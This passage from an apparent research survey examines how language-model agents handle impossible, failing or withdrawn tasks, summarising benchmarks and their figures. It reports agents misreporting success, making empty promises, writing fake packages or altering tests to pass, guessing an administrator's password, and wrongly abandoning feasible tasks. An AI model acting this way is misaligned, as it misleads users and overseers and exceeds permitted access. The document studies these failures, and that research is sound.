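Cheng and colleagues also divided the work between a planner, which breaks the task down before any tool call, and an executor, which carries out the plan. They report that the false continue rate fell from 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone to 17.5% when it executed plans made by GPT-5.5. Since GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, much of the fall could come from GPT-5.5 being better at judging feasibility. The results for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are better evidence that planning itself helps, because its rate was 57.8% alone and 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. However, the researchers tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that called every task impossible would have had a perfect score.

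### When nobody asks

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) test agents under conditions closer to ordinary use in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents in simulated websites and office software until the current page showed that part of the task was impossible. They then saved everything the agent had seen, gave it to a range of models and asked each for its next action. The models could always report the problem or message the user, but they were not told to check first whether the task was feasible.

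In one case, the user wanted a list of incidents sorted by "Company eye", a column that didn't exist. An agent built on GPT-4o selected the "Company" column instead. Another agent had to sort a catalogue by "Heavy shoulder", also an invented name, and clicked on an element that it assumed was the right heading. A third had to order six laptops with an option that the order form lacked. It set the quantity and clicked "Order Now" without mentioning the option. Zhang and colleagues also describe agents that report success before they have achieved it.

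A judge model gave each action 2 points if the agent reported the problem, 1 if it looked further (by scrolling down, for example) and 0 if it acted as though the goal were achievable. On impossible goals, the models that could process all the cases scored 0 between 41% and 65% of the time. These figures are rough, since the judge matched human scores on only about 76% of a 160-case sample, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Giving only 1 point for looking further is debatable. Zhang and colleagues do so because the frozen page already contains enough evidence, but it seems sensible for an agent to scroll once before declaring a field missing.

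Newer models have the same problem. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to prompt agents to check whether a task is feasible. They took screenshots with feasible instructions, used models to rewrite the instructions so that they conflicted with themselves or with the screen, and had people check the results. For example, if an instruction asks for a click on the red button and every button is blue, the agent should end the task and report the conflict. When the instruction conflicted with the screen, GPT-5 ended the task in 1.14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.50%. Adding a short prompt to check feasibility first raised these rates to 48.40% and 42.16%. The rate for one agent specialised for phone screens rose only from 0.23% to 0.80%.

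The size of this effect won't be exactly the same on other tasks, but it suggests that FeasiGen's rates overstate how well agents do without such a prompt. Failure to recognise the conflict also explains only some of the failures. Huang and colleagues found agents that never checked the instruction, but also agents that mentioned the conflict and clicked anyway.

An explicit message from a tool can help agents recognise that a task cannot be done, but the effect varies widely between models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests agents on unanswerable questions, first with an ordinary search tool that returns irrelevant passages and then with one that returns a refusal. The refusal raised the average abstention rate from 24.4% to 83.7% across two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models evidently do not always abstain more often. For the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus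 5.5, the refusal raised the rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the prompt brought it to 17.3%. Search-R1, whose training never rewarded the answer "unknown", abstained in under 1% of cases.

### Promises and substitutes

An agent can also hide the fact that a task can't be done by promising to do it later. Suppose the workshop agent finds that the booking tool is gone and replies, "I'll book the room as soon as the tool is back." The user may stop looking for a room. But if the harness runs the agent only when she writes, it won't notice that the tool is back until her next message.

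*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or harness can carry out. The agent may have no tool for the action, it may not be running at the promised time, or it may promise that somebody else will act when it has no way to involve that person. A tester can determine whether a promise is empty as soon as the agent makes it by checking the agent's set-up.

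The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow, and gave them to four small open models. With no tools and no information about the harness, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. A larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. About half the requests came from templates, and these produced more failures than requests from real collections. The judge also marked some acceptable replies as failures. Even if every disagreement with human labels counted in the small models' favour, their failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

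An agent asked to make software run may build a missing component itself. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents code that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The code's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests. Without countermeasures, a simple agent that Matter built for the study did so in all 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and all 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

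A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own, and neither model used it. An explicit rule against fake packages, with an instruction to stop and explain, worked better. Luna reported failure in every run. Qwen faked the package in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until the 60-step limit. When Matter combined the rule with a reporting tool that ended the run, neither model cheated, and only one Qwen run reached the limit. Matter did not test the rule and tool without the forced ending, so the study cannot show how much the ending added.

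These cases also show that whether a task can be done depends on which means are permitted. An agent that is allowed to write its own package can make the tests pass, but it still cannot achieve the goal because it cannot supply the package that the user's code needs.

### Calling a feasible task impossible

Agents also make the opposite error, declaring a task impossible when they could have completed it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to send a presentation to a coworker. After some trouble with the chat program, it said it couldn't reach the right part of the interface and told the user to send the file manually. Zhang and colleagues class this as premature because the agent could still have tried other approaches.

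The natural measure is the false stop rate, the share of tasks that the agent abandons even though they are achievable and still wanted. This includes tasks the agent leaves unfinished without judging them impossible, which need separate treatment. Cheng and colleagues don't report this rate, but they do report a combined score that gives an agent one point for stopping on an infeasible task and one point for completing a feasible one. GPT-5.5 has the highest average among the single models, at 61.2%. However, an agent that fails a feasible task loses the same point whether it wrongly stopped or tried and got it wrong.

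The combined score also depends on how many infeasible tasks the test contains. τ-bench has 107 infeasible tasks and 165 feasible ones. An agent that replied STOP to everything would be useless, but it would score 107 out of 272, or 39.3%, which is higher than all nine models, including GPT-5.5 at 37.1%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had by far the lowest false continue rates, and they also completed the fewest original tasks. They may have been worse at the tasks or rejected more feasible ones. A separate false stop rate would help distinguish these explanations.

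Other studies give a better measure of how much caution reduces success on feasible instructions. With Huang and colleagues' feasibility prompt, GPT-5's success rate on these instructions stayed at 76.22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.5 percentage points and one specialised agent, OS-Atlas, lost 5.6. Huang and colleagues also identified patterns in a model's internal activity that mark a conflicting instruction, and pushed the model towards ending the task when these patterns appeared. Together with the prompt, this raised the rate of correct stops on screen conflicts from 7.44% to 71.40% for the largest model they modified, which lost only one point on feasible instructions. Its smaller versions lost between 3 and 5 points.

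Tang and colleagues found a worse trade-off when they gave models a working scheduler and added firm rules never to promise an action they had not scheduled. Failures fell by 4.4 percentage points, but refusals of requests that the models could have met rose by 8.8 points. Checking each finished reply and rewriting only the faulty ones cut failures by 12.5 points and raised refusals by 0.8 points. Matter's agents never refused the one feasible set-up in the study, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about harder cases.

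### How sure an agent should be

A designer can usually make an agent attempt fewer infeasible tasks by letting it refuse more feasible ones, or the reverse. *MEGA-GUI* (2025), a system for finding items on a screen, includes a separate check that reasons about each instruction before accepting or refusing it. In one configuration, the check refused 68.5% of infeasible instructions and wrongly refused 3.3% of feasible ones. In a stricter configuration, these rates rose to 78.0% and 5.3%. The test had only 54 infeasible instructions, so the figures are uncertain, but they are good enough for a worked example.

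Suppose 5% of a thousand instructions are infeasible. The stricter check would catch about 5 more of the 50 infeasible instructions and wrongly refuse 19 more of the 950 feasible ones. If half were infeasible, it would catch about 48 more and wrongly refuse 10 more. If the two errors are equally bad, the stricter check is better only when more than about 17% of instructions are infeasible. In FeasiGen about 31% of the tasks are infeasible, and in Huang and colleagues' test nearly half are. An agent tuned to do well on such a mixture would probably refuse too often where most requests are feasible.

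The errors rarely cost the same, however. Let p be the probability, given the agent's evidence, that the task is infeasible. Let G be the cost of going on with an infeasible task and A the cost of abandoning a feasible one. If the agent has to choose between the two, it should stop when

```
p · G  >  (1 − p) · A,     that is, when     p  >  A / (A + G)
```

If stopping wrongly is nine times as bad as wasting an attempt, the agent should be more than 90% sure that the task is impossible before it stops. The classical theories set no such standard of evidence for their impossibility condition.

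The workshop agent that has checked one building should need strong evidence before it stops, because continuing takes only a few more searches, while a false report that no room is available could lead the user to cancel her workshop. Continuing does much more harm when an agent is about to fake a package or promise a reminder it cannot send, because the user may rely on the result, so that agent should stop on weaker evidence.

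The agent can often also gather more evidence before it chooses. Checking the second building takes one turn and may settle the question. If no quick check is left, the agent can tell the user what it has tried and what is missing, which makes a mistake much easier for her to correct.

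## Continuing after recognising failure

Better recognition helps only if the agent acts on what it recognises. Some of Huang and colleagues' agents mentioned that an instruction conflicted with the screen and then clicked anyway, but a test on single screenshots can't show what agents do as failures pile up. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, followed agents through whole runs of failures and recorded separately what they judged, what they expected and what they did. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built MIRAGE-Bench.)

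### A search tool that fails on schedule

The agents had to answer two-hop questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, using facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which could be searching the library, looking up a keyword in the current article, or finishing with an answer. The basic prompt did not include this limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

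To simulate a tool failure, the harness replaced the tool's result with a paragraph from another question's library, so the agent received fluent but irrelevant text. The researchers ran every question under six schedules. The tool always worked in one, always failed in another, and recovered after one, two or three failures in three more. In the last, it worked twice and then failed for good. An agent would therefore do badly on some schedules if it always gave up at the first bad result or if it never gave up.

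After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model on the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and recorded the answer as its judgement. They discarded the copy so the question could not influence the run. On another copy, they asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued, and how likely if it answered now. They counted the agent's next move in the real run as its action.

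### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that answers after five useless results may have stopped because of those results, or it may always answer on its sixth action. If the tool fails from the start, we can't tell which, because the run of useless results grows by one with every action. The researchers' first measure had this flaw. It compared how often agents answered after four or five useless results with how often they answered after one or two, and a simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action scored +0.50.

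Their better measure, Δ, compares histories of the same length. Let t be the number of results so far and s the number of useless judgements in a row up to now. A history is unbroken if the agent judged every result useless, and broken if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful:

```
unbroken:   s = t
broken:     1 ≤ s ≤ t − 2

Δ  =  Σ w_t · (u_t − b_t)  /  Σ w_t          for t = 3, 4, 5, 6
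w_t  =  U_t · B_t / (U_t + B_t)
```

U_t and B_t are the numbers of unbroken and broken histories with t results, and u_t and b_t are the respective shares in which the agent answers next. The weights are larger for lengths with many histories of both kinds. The eighth action doesn't count because it is the agent's last chance to answer.

As an invented example, suppose there are 60 unbroken and 20 broken histories at each of t = 3, 4 and 5. Each length then has the same weight, 60 × 20 / 80 = 15, so Δ is the plain average of the three differences.

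| How the agent decides | u − b after 3 results | after 4 | after 5 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers after five results | 0 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Waits for its last action | 0 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 0 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 1 − 0 | +0.33 |
| Answers in a quarter of broken histories and never in unbroken ones | 0 − 0.25 | 0 − 0.25 | 0 − 0.25 | −0.25 |

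The first two agents score zero because they treat both kinds of history alike. The third follows its rule perfectly but scores only a third of the maximum, because the rule applies at only one of the three lengths. An agent that stopped after three useless results would score 1, and one that waited for seven would score 0, because Δ is measured only up to six results. The sign of Δ is therefore more informative than its size, and a higher value doesn't make one stopping rule better than another.

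The last agent might be behaving sensibly, because an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer. A negative Δ alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores useless results. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of having found something useful from the effect of useless results. For the unaided models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each further judgement that a result was useless lowered the probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so these agents became no readier to stop as useless results accumulated.

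### What the agents judged and what they did

Wherever the researchers recorded judgements, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. When a search first turned up one of the two paragraphs that mattered, most models called it useful in 77–98% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B in only 57%, so the agents weren't simply calling everything useless.

Yet after judging five search results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the rest, the five agents nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, the model trained to search. Search-R1 answered 29 of 165, but it also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgements are hard to interpret.

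Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five judgements of "useless" on 284 questions. It answered only one of these questions when left to continue, but was right on 114 when the harness made it answer after the fifth judgement. The tool had supplied nothing, so these answers came from what the model had learned in training. The smaller models knew less, but they were still right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point, compared with at most 7% if they carried on.

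Agents often comment on a result in their own reasoning before they act. For the four open models, these comments agreed with the one-word replies at 87–96% of the points compared, which suggests that the replies reflect real judgements even though they were given on a discarded copy. If we count only the written comments, the three smaller models answered after five useless results on no more than 0.4% of questions.

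The agents may have known the results were useless but expected the next search to work. This may explain some of Qwen3-8B's persistence, since it overestimated its chances of success if it continued. It doesn't explain why the other two small models continued even when they rated answering now as the better option. Llama-3.1-8B gave that rating at 595 points but answered at only 32 of them, and Qwen2.5-7B gave it at 2,443 points but answered at only 267.

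The researchers devised Δ after seeing earlier results, so it might have fitted only those results. To check, they wrote down its predictions and then repeated the test on 300 new questions. All nineteen predictions held, although the team hadn't deposited them with an outside registry. A fact-checking task showed the same pattern. The failures were artificial, however, and a paragraph about something else is easy to spot. When the researchers used the question's own pages with the crucial sentences removed, the four open models called them useless only 76–97% of the time. The gap narrowed but remained, with the models answering 5–21% of questions after judging pages useless five times.

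### Telling the agent and forcing it

If agents continue because they lack information, supplying it should make them stop when the evidence warrants it. The researchers tried this in several ways and compared the results with a rule that the harness enforces. The table gives Δ for each.

| What changes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
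| Prompt permits answers from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Prompt also states the budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Prompt also states a cost per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Harness displays the count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Prompt states the stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Harness enforces the stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

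Allowing the models to answer from memory hardly changed the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B answer sooner, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result.

With the budget stated and a counter of remaining actions, the three smaller models did answer, mostly on the last possible action. By success alone, this looks as good as the enforced rule, and Qwen2.5-7B did better, getting 32.8% of questions right with the budget stated and 23.7% under the enforced rule. But when the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the median answer of these models on a failing tool moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls rose from 7.0 to 14.4 per question, while its success there went from 5.7% to 5.0%. Under the enforced rule, its median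 answer stayed at the sixth action.

When the prompt stated a penalty of 0.05 points per call, against 1 point for a correct answer, the smaller models still answered at the deadline. Qwen3-32B's timing depended partly on the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5's timing did not, but it answered almost every question and got 66.3% right, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule. Fixes to the test program gave the newer runs a small advantage, but on score alone the prompt was the better choice for this model.

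Showing agents how many useless results they have had in a row tests whether they had lost track. At every step, the harness added this count and the agent's latest judgement to the conversation, and prompted the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three models tested still didn't stop in response to the count.

Under the stated rule, agents had to stop searching and answer from their own knowledge after five consecutive useless results. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, with Claude Haiku 4.5 answering on 56.5% of the questions where the tool never worked. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their own judgements.

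The enforced rule has the same content, but the harness counts the judgements and, after the fifth, leaves the agent no action except to answer. Δ is positive by design here, so overall success is the more useful measure. It rose for every model, by between 2.2 and 9.7 percentage points, and only the smallest gain, for Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions, was not statistically significant. Some of the gain probably comes from making agents answer at all. When the researchers replaced the judgements with random ones, keeping the same proportion of "useless" verdicts, the smaller models still gained between 0.5 and 3.5 points over working unaided. The real judgements added another 1.1 to 2.9 points.

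The threshold of five failures also suits this test, in which tools that recover do so within three failures. In an extra experiment where tools recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%.

### Belief without its consequence

As soon as Cohen and Levesque's agent believes that a goal is impossible, it no longer has the goal. Nothing in a language-model agent's loop guarantees this. The model produces judgements and actions when asked for them, but its actions need not depend on its judgements. A designer who adopts the impossibility condition as a specification therefore also has to make the agent's actions depend on its judgements. Training the model to recognise failure more reliably might not change when it stops.

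This evidence does not show that the agents broke the classical axioms. Even five consecutive judgements that "the last result was useless" are much weaker than the belief that "this tool will never help". An agent with a strict persistent goal of getting the answer from this tool would have to keep searching until it held the stronger belief, which the researchers never asked about. The agents may not have concluded from their judgements that the tool had failed for good, or they may have reached that conclusion without acting on it. The enforced rule does not depend on the agent taking either step.

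In this test, the agent gives up on a source but keeps the goal of answering the question, and falls back on memory to do so. The success figures are therefore limited evidence about abandoning a hopeless goal. Claude Haiku 4.5's 114 correct answers came with 170 failures, and the scoring treats a wrong answer as no worse than none. Most users would rather read "I couldn't find this" than a confident guess, but the test gives no credit for it. The test also can't distinguish an agent that kept searching because it was reluctant to guess from one that ignored its own judgement. Permission to guess should have removed that reluctance, and it didn't make the agents stop in line with the evidence, but they were never offered an honest report of failure as an accepted way to end the task.

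Some agents did better when they could switch to another source. The researchers added a second search tool that always worked, and the prompt recommended using it when the first returned nothing useful. When the first tool always failed, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after one useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%, and its success rate fell from 50% when the first tool worked to 5%.

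### Stronger models and other tasks

Most of these experiments used small open models, and their results held only partly for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested. Unaided, it answered 69 of the 100 questions where the tool never worked. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgements, so they compared tools that failed from the start with tools that failed from the third result, again at the same step. Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start. But the unaided model still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had taken effect.

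Reasoning mode didn't close the gap either. With it on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions with a failing tool, up from 11%. But it also answered before seeing a genuine result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

In a test closer to everyday work, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight coding agents ordinary bugs to fix and then introduced faults in the agents' working environment. In one set-up, the folder with the buggy code was read-only and the agent lacked permission to change that. For each environment fault, the researchers wrote a rule for when the agent had enough evidence to know that it needed outside help, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions. Each run had a limit of 80 steps. The table covers runs in which only outside help could restore progress.

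| Model | Bugs fixed when nothing was broken (%) | Tool calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that the harness had to end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 56.2 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 59.5 | 48.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 90.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0 | 21.9 | 0.6 |
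| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1 | 14.6 | 0.6 |

The agent collected enough evidence in 98.6% of these runs, after about seven or eight steps on average, but it used up the budget in 33.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much as it had with the broken search tool. The two GPT-5.6 models are the best counterexample so far because they always stopped on their own. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because the weakest model in the table almost always stopped too.

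Unlike the search experiment, this study used the researchers' rule to determine when the evidence was sufficient and didn't ask the agents what they had concluded. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the agents judged the evidence poorly or judged it well and failed to act. The table does show that persistence can be unsafe as well as wasteful. In 3.8% of the runs, the agent made at least one unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password, and in all of these runs it made at least one such request after the evidence was sufficient.

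Changing the instructions and tools helped a great deal here. Chen and colleagues added a tool that ends the run and files a request for human help, and told agents to use it for persistent faults they couldn't fix. Among runs with sufficient evidence, the share that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share across all runs fell from 90.4% to 25.8%. Agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the gain must come from the more explicit exit, the instruction to use it, or both. The change had a small downside, because agents in ten runs asked for help with a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

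Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the new tool. In a separate test, a harness reminder setting out the accumulated evidence raised the share of blocked runs in which the model asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. This result contrasts with that of the displayed count in the search experiment, perhaps because the reminder appeared only once the evidence was complete and included a partly filled-in request form.

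The gap between recognising a problem and responding well to it also appears in decisions unrelated to stopping. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain every order in writing. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 did worse overall than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that a port was congested, but counted the goods stuck there as available and ordered nothing, even though its shelves were already empty. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with so many extra orders that they cost more than the closure itself. Weeks in which a model correctly diagnosed the problem ended in shortages more often than weeks in which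 it didn't, but this doesn't mean that diagnosis did harm, since the worst weeks were also the easiest to notice.

Two studies looked inside the model for the gap between what it recognises and what it does. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a model's internal activity to determine whether it recognised that it needed a tool. When its decision about using a tool didn't match its need, the error usually arose after that recognition. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated what one model, gpt-oss-20b, believed about its position in a small maze and how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given that belief. Written reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268 on their scale. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly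 reported that a wall blocked the way but still walked into it.

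## Following instructions that have been replaced or withdrawn

Agents often act on instructions that the user has replaced or withdrawn. Stopping ought to be easier when a user cancels a task than when a tool breaks, because the agent doesn't have to work out from its results that it should stop. When several people share an agent, it may also abandon one person's task because somebody else told it to.

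For an assistant, the reason q in a relativized goal is "the user still wants this". If q is false, the agent is allowed to drop the goal but doesn't have to, so suppose the designer has added a rule requiring it to. The agent still has to find out whether q is true, and how it can do so depends on what has changed.

The user may withdraw the whole goal by writing "The workshop is off, don't book anything." That makes q false, and the agent should stop searching. If it has already booked a room, it should also tell her, because stopping doesn't undo the booking.

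She may instead replace part of the goal by writing that thirty people are coming, not twenty. She still wants a room on Tuesday, so the agent can keep its list of free rooms, but it has to discard its conclusion that the room in the second building is large enough. Starting over would waste work, while continuing unchanged would lead the agent to book a room that is too small.

Events can also make the goal pointless without anyone telling the agent. Suppose the only speaker declines the invitation, and the agent can see this in the calendar but the user hasn't looked. The workshop probably won't happen, but the user still wants the room, so q is true even though her reason for wanting it has gone. The agent should tell her before it books anything, but it has no grounds for dropping the goal on its own. If the designer chose "the workshop is going ahead" as q, the agent could drop the goal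 without asking. But it would then have to judge whether the workshop can go ahead without its speaker, which the user can judge much better. Whichever reason the designer chooses, the agent can check it only if the task record contains it.

### Old instructions in a long conversation

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure how much outdated instructions affect an agent's work. They treat a task as a set of goals that a simulated user can change in three ways:

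```
Add(g):           G_{t+1} = G_t ∪ {g}
Delete(g):        G_{t+1} = G_t \ {g}
Replace(g, g′):   G_{t+1} = (G_t \ {g}) ∪ {g′}
```

G_t is the set of goals after t changes. For example, a user might ask for a room on Tuesday for twenty people with a projector, then change twenty to thirty and drop the projector. The final set is a room on Tuesday for thirty people. The grader checks only this final set.

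The researchers took tasks that a program or a judge model can grade, including programming, school mathematics, database queries and tool calls, and added outdated information in two forms. A variant is a wrong value that the simulated user later replaces with the right one, and a decoy is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating the current request.

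They kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. This filter is sensible because obeying a withdrawn requirement is often harmless. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models partway through web tasks to add, correct or withdraw a detail. For comparison, they ran the same tasks without the interruption but graded them against the user's final wishes. Without the interruption, most models almost never succeeded on tasks where the user corrected a detail, but they did much better where the user withdrew one. For example, an agent looking for a workshop room may well find a suitable one even if it still insists on a projector the user no longer needs, but a room on Tuesday is no use if the user has moved the workshop to Wednesday.

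In IntentFlux's main test, eight models attempted 125 tasks, first with the final task given in a single message and then in conversations where the task changed. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model earned full marks. The easy version had at most one variant of each goal and one decoy, and the hard version had up to five of each.

| Model | Final task in one message (%) | Easy changes (%) | Hard changes (%) | Loss, hard changes (points) |
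|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 26.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 38.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 18.4 | 40.8 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 20.0 | 38.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 23.2 | 34.4 |

The drop across all 125 tasks understates the loss, because Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks on the 42 tasks that asked for a summary or a description of a table, even when the instructions stayed the same. On the other 83 tasks, its fully correct answers fell from 79 to 33 when the instructions changed.

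Longer conversations might explain some of this, since models also lose track of instructions that never change. In a control test, Qwen3.5-122B received the final task in the first message, followed by neutral confirmations until the conversation had as many turns as the one in which the task changed. Its mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the confirmations and 0.469 with the changes. Length alone therefore lowered the overall score only slightly. On the school mathematics problems, however, the model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 in both long conversations, so the changes did not lower the score any further than length alone did.

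Zhang, Cao and colleagues warn that a failed task need not be due to a particular outdated item, so these losses are not the rate at which agents follow instructions that no longer apply. When they inspected conversations in which the user had deleted a goal, the agents had often correctly left it out of the answer and failed for some other reason. In the tool-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field of the call. The agent had picked up the change but lost track of what it applied to. Over-persistence therefore accounts for only part of the loss, and the study doesn't measure how large a part.

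The researchers also propose a fix, a harness called StateForge. After each user message, a model updates a list of active requirements, removing whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. The harness then inserts the list just before the user's latest message. On conversations of medium difficulty, StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two harnesses that only compressed the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old value and the new one.

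The list itself may not explain the improvement. In a rerun that gave every method a similar number of model calls, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference well within the margin of error. In the original comparison, the model scored only 0.549 when given a perfectly correct list with the old conversation still in its history, far below its single-message score.

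A user may avoid some of the trouble by restating her request. In a separate test with 100 delivery, travel and shopping tasks, an agent using tools had a partial-credit score of 0.697 when the user stated the final task at the outset, 0.594 when the request changed during the conversation, and 0.720 when the user restated the whole changed request at the end. The agent fully completed 19% of tasks in all three conditions, so the restatement improved only partial credit.

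### Revisions in the middle of a web task

In IntentFlux's main test, the user finishes changing her mind before the agent has to deliver anything. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have already done some of the work. Its benchmark contains 181 web tasks, such as finding a flight, in which the user revises the request as the agent progresses. She may add a requirement ("only nonstop flights"), replace one outright, or replace one only if the agent finds on the website that a condition is met. For example, she may accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

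Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a milestone, such as seeing the first search results. Zou and colleagues had sent their interruptions 60% of the way through a run, measured against an earlier run of the same task. But agents work in different ways, so at the same percentage one agent can still be searching while another is almost finished. On nearly half the tasks that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues examined, the agents reached the same milestone more than 40 percentage points apart.

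| Model | Requirements met (%) | Tasks with every requirement met (%) | Revisions with a fitting early response (%) | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 42.5 | 69.4 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8 | 43.1 | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1 | 36.5 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4 | 39.2 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8 | 28.2 | 68.8 | 24.9 |

Agents responded early to about two-thirds of revised requests, meaning that at least one of their next three actions served the revised request. But for four of the five models, revisions that got an early response ended up only two to five percentage points better satisfied than those that didn't.

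The paper describes three kinds of failure. In the first, agents responded to a revision but later broke it. In the second, an agent correctly worked out that the user's condition held and that a cheaper option had become acceptable, but still picked the more expensive one. This resembles the agents that judged a search tool useless and kept searching. In the third, the harness restarts the browser after a revision, and the agent repeats its earlier work until it runs out of steps.

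The scores in the table don't show how much harm the revisions did, because the table includes no unrevised runs. The researchers made that comparison only for 30 tasks with added requirements. Across the five models, giving the requirements gradually improved the score in 48 cases, lowered it in 42 and made no difference in 60. An added requirement doesn't make earlier ones outdated, which may be why the large loss in IntentFlux doesn't appear here. Every model scored lower on tasks with replaced requirements than on tasks with added ones in the shorter navigation tasks, and higher in the longer research tasks. However, the two groups contain different tasks, so these differences may not come from the type of revision.

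The scoring is also harsh on runs that end before the harness has delivered a revision. It counts the requirements in that revision as unmet, although the agent never saw them. A slow agent can therefore be scored as if it had ignored the user.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to compare ways of handling an agent's earlier work when the request changes. When the harness combined the original request and its revisions into one current instruction and changed nothing else, the average share of requirements met rose from 64.7% to 71.8%, and the agent took fewer actions. Clearing the history as well reduced the score to 66.3%. Restarting the browser lowered it to 58.6% with the original messages and 52.5% with the combined instruction. The exact figures may not carry over to other models, since only one was tested, but it makes sense for the agent to update its goal and keep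 whatever the change hasn't invalidated.

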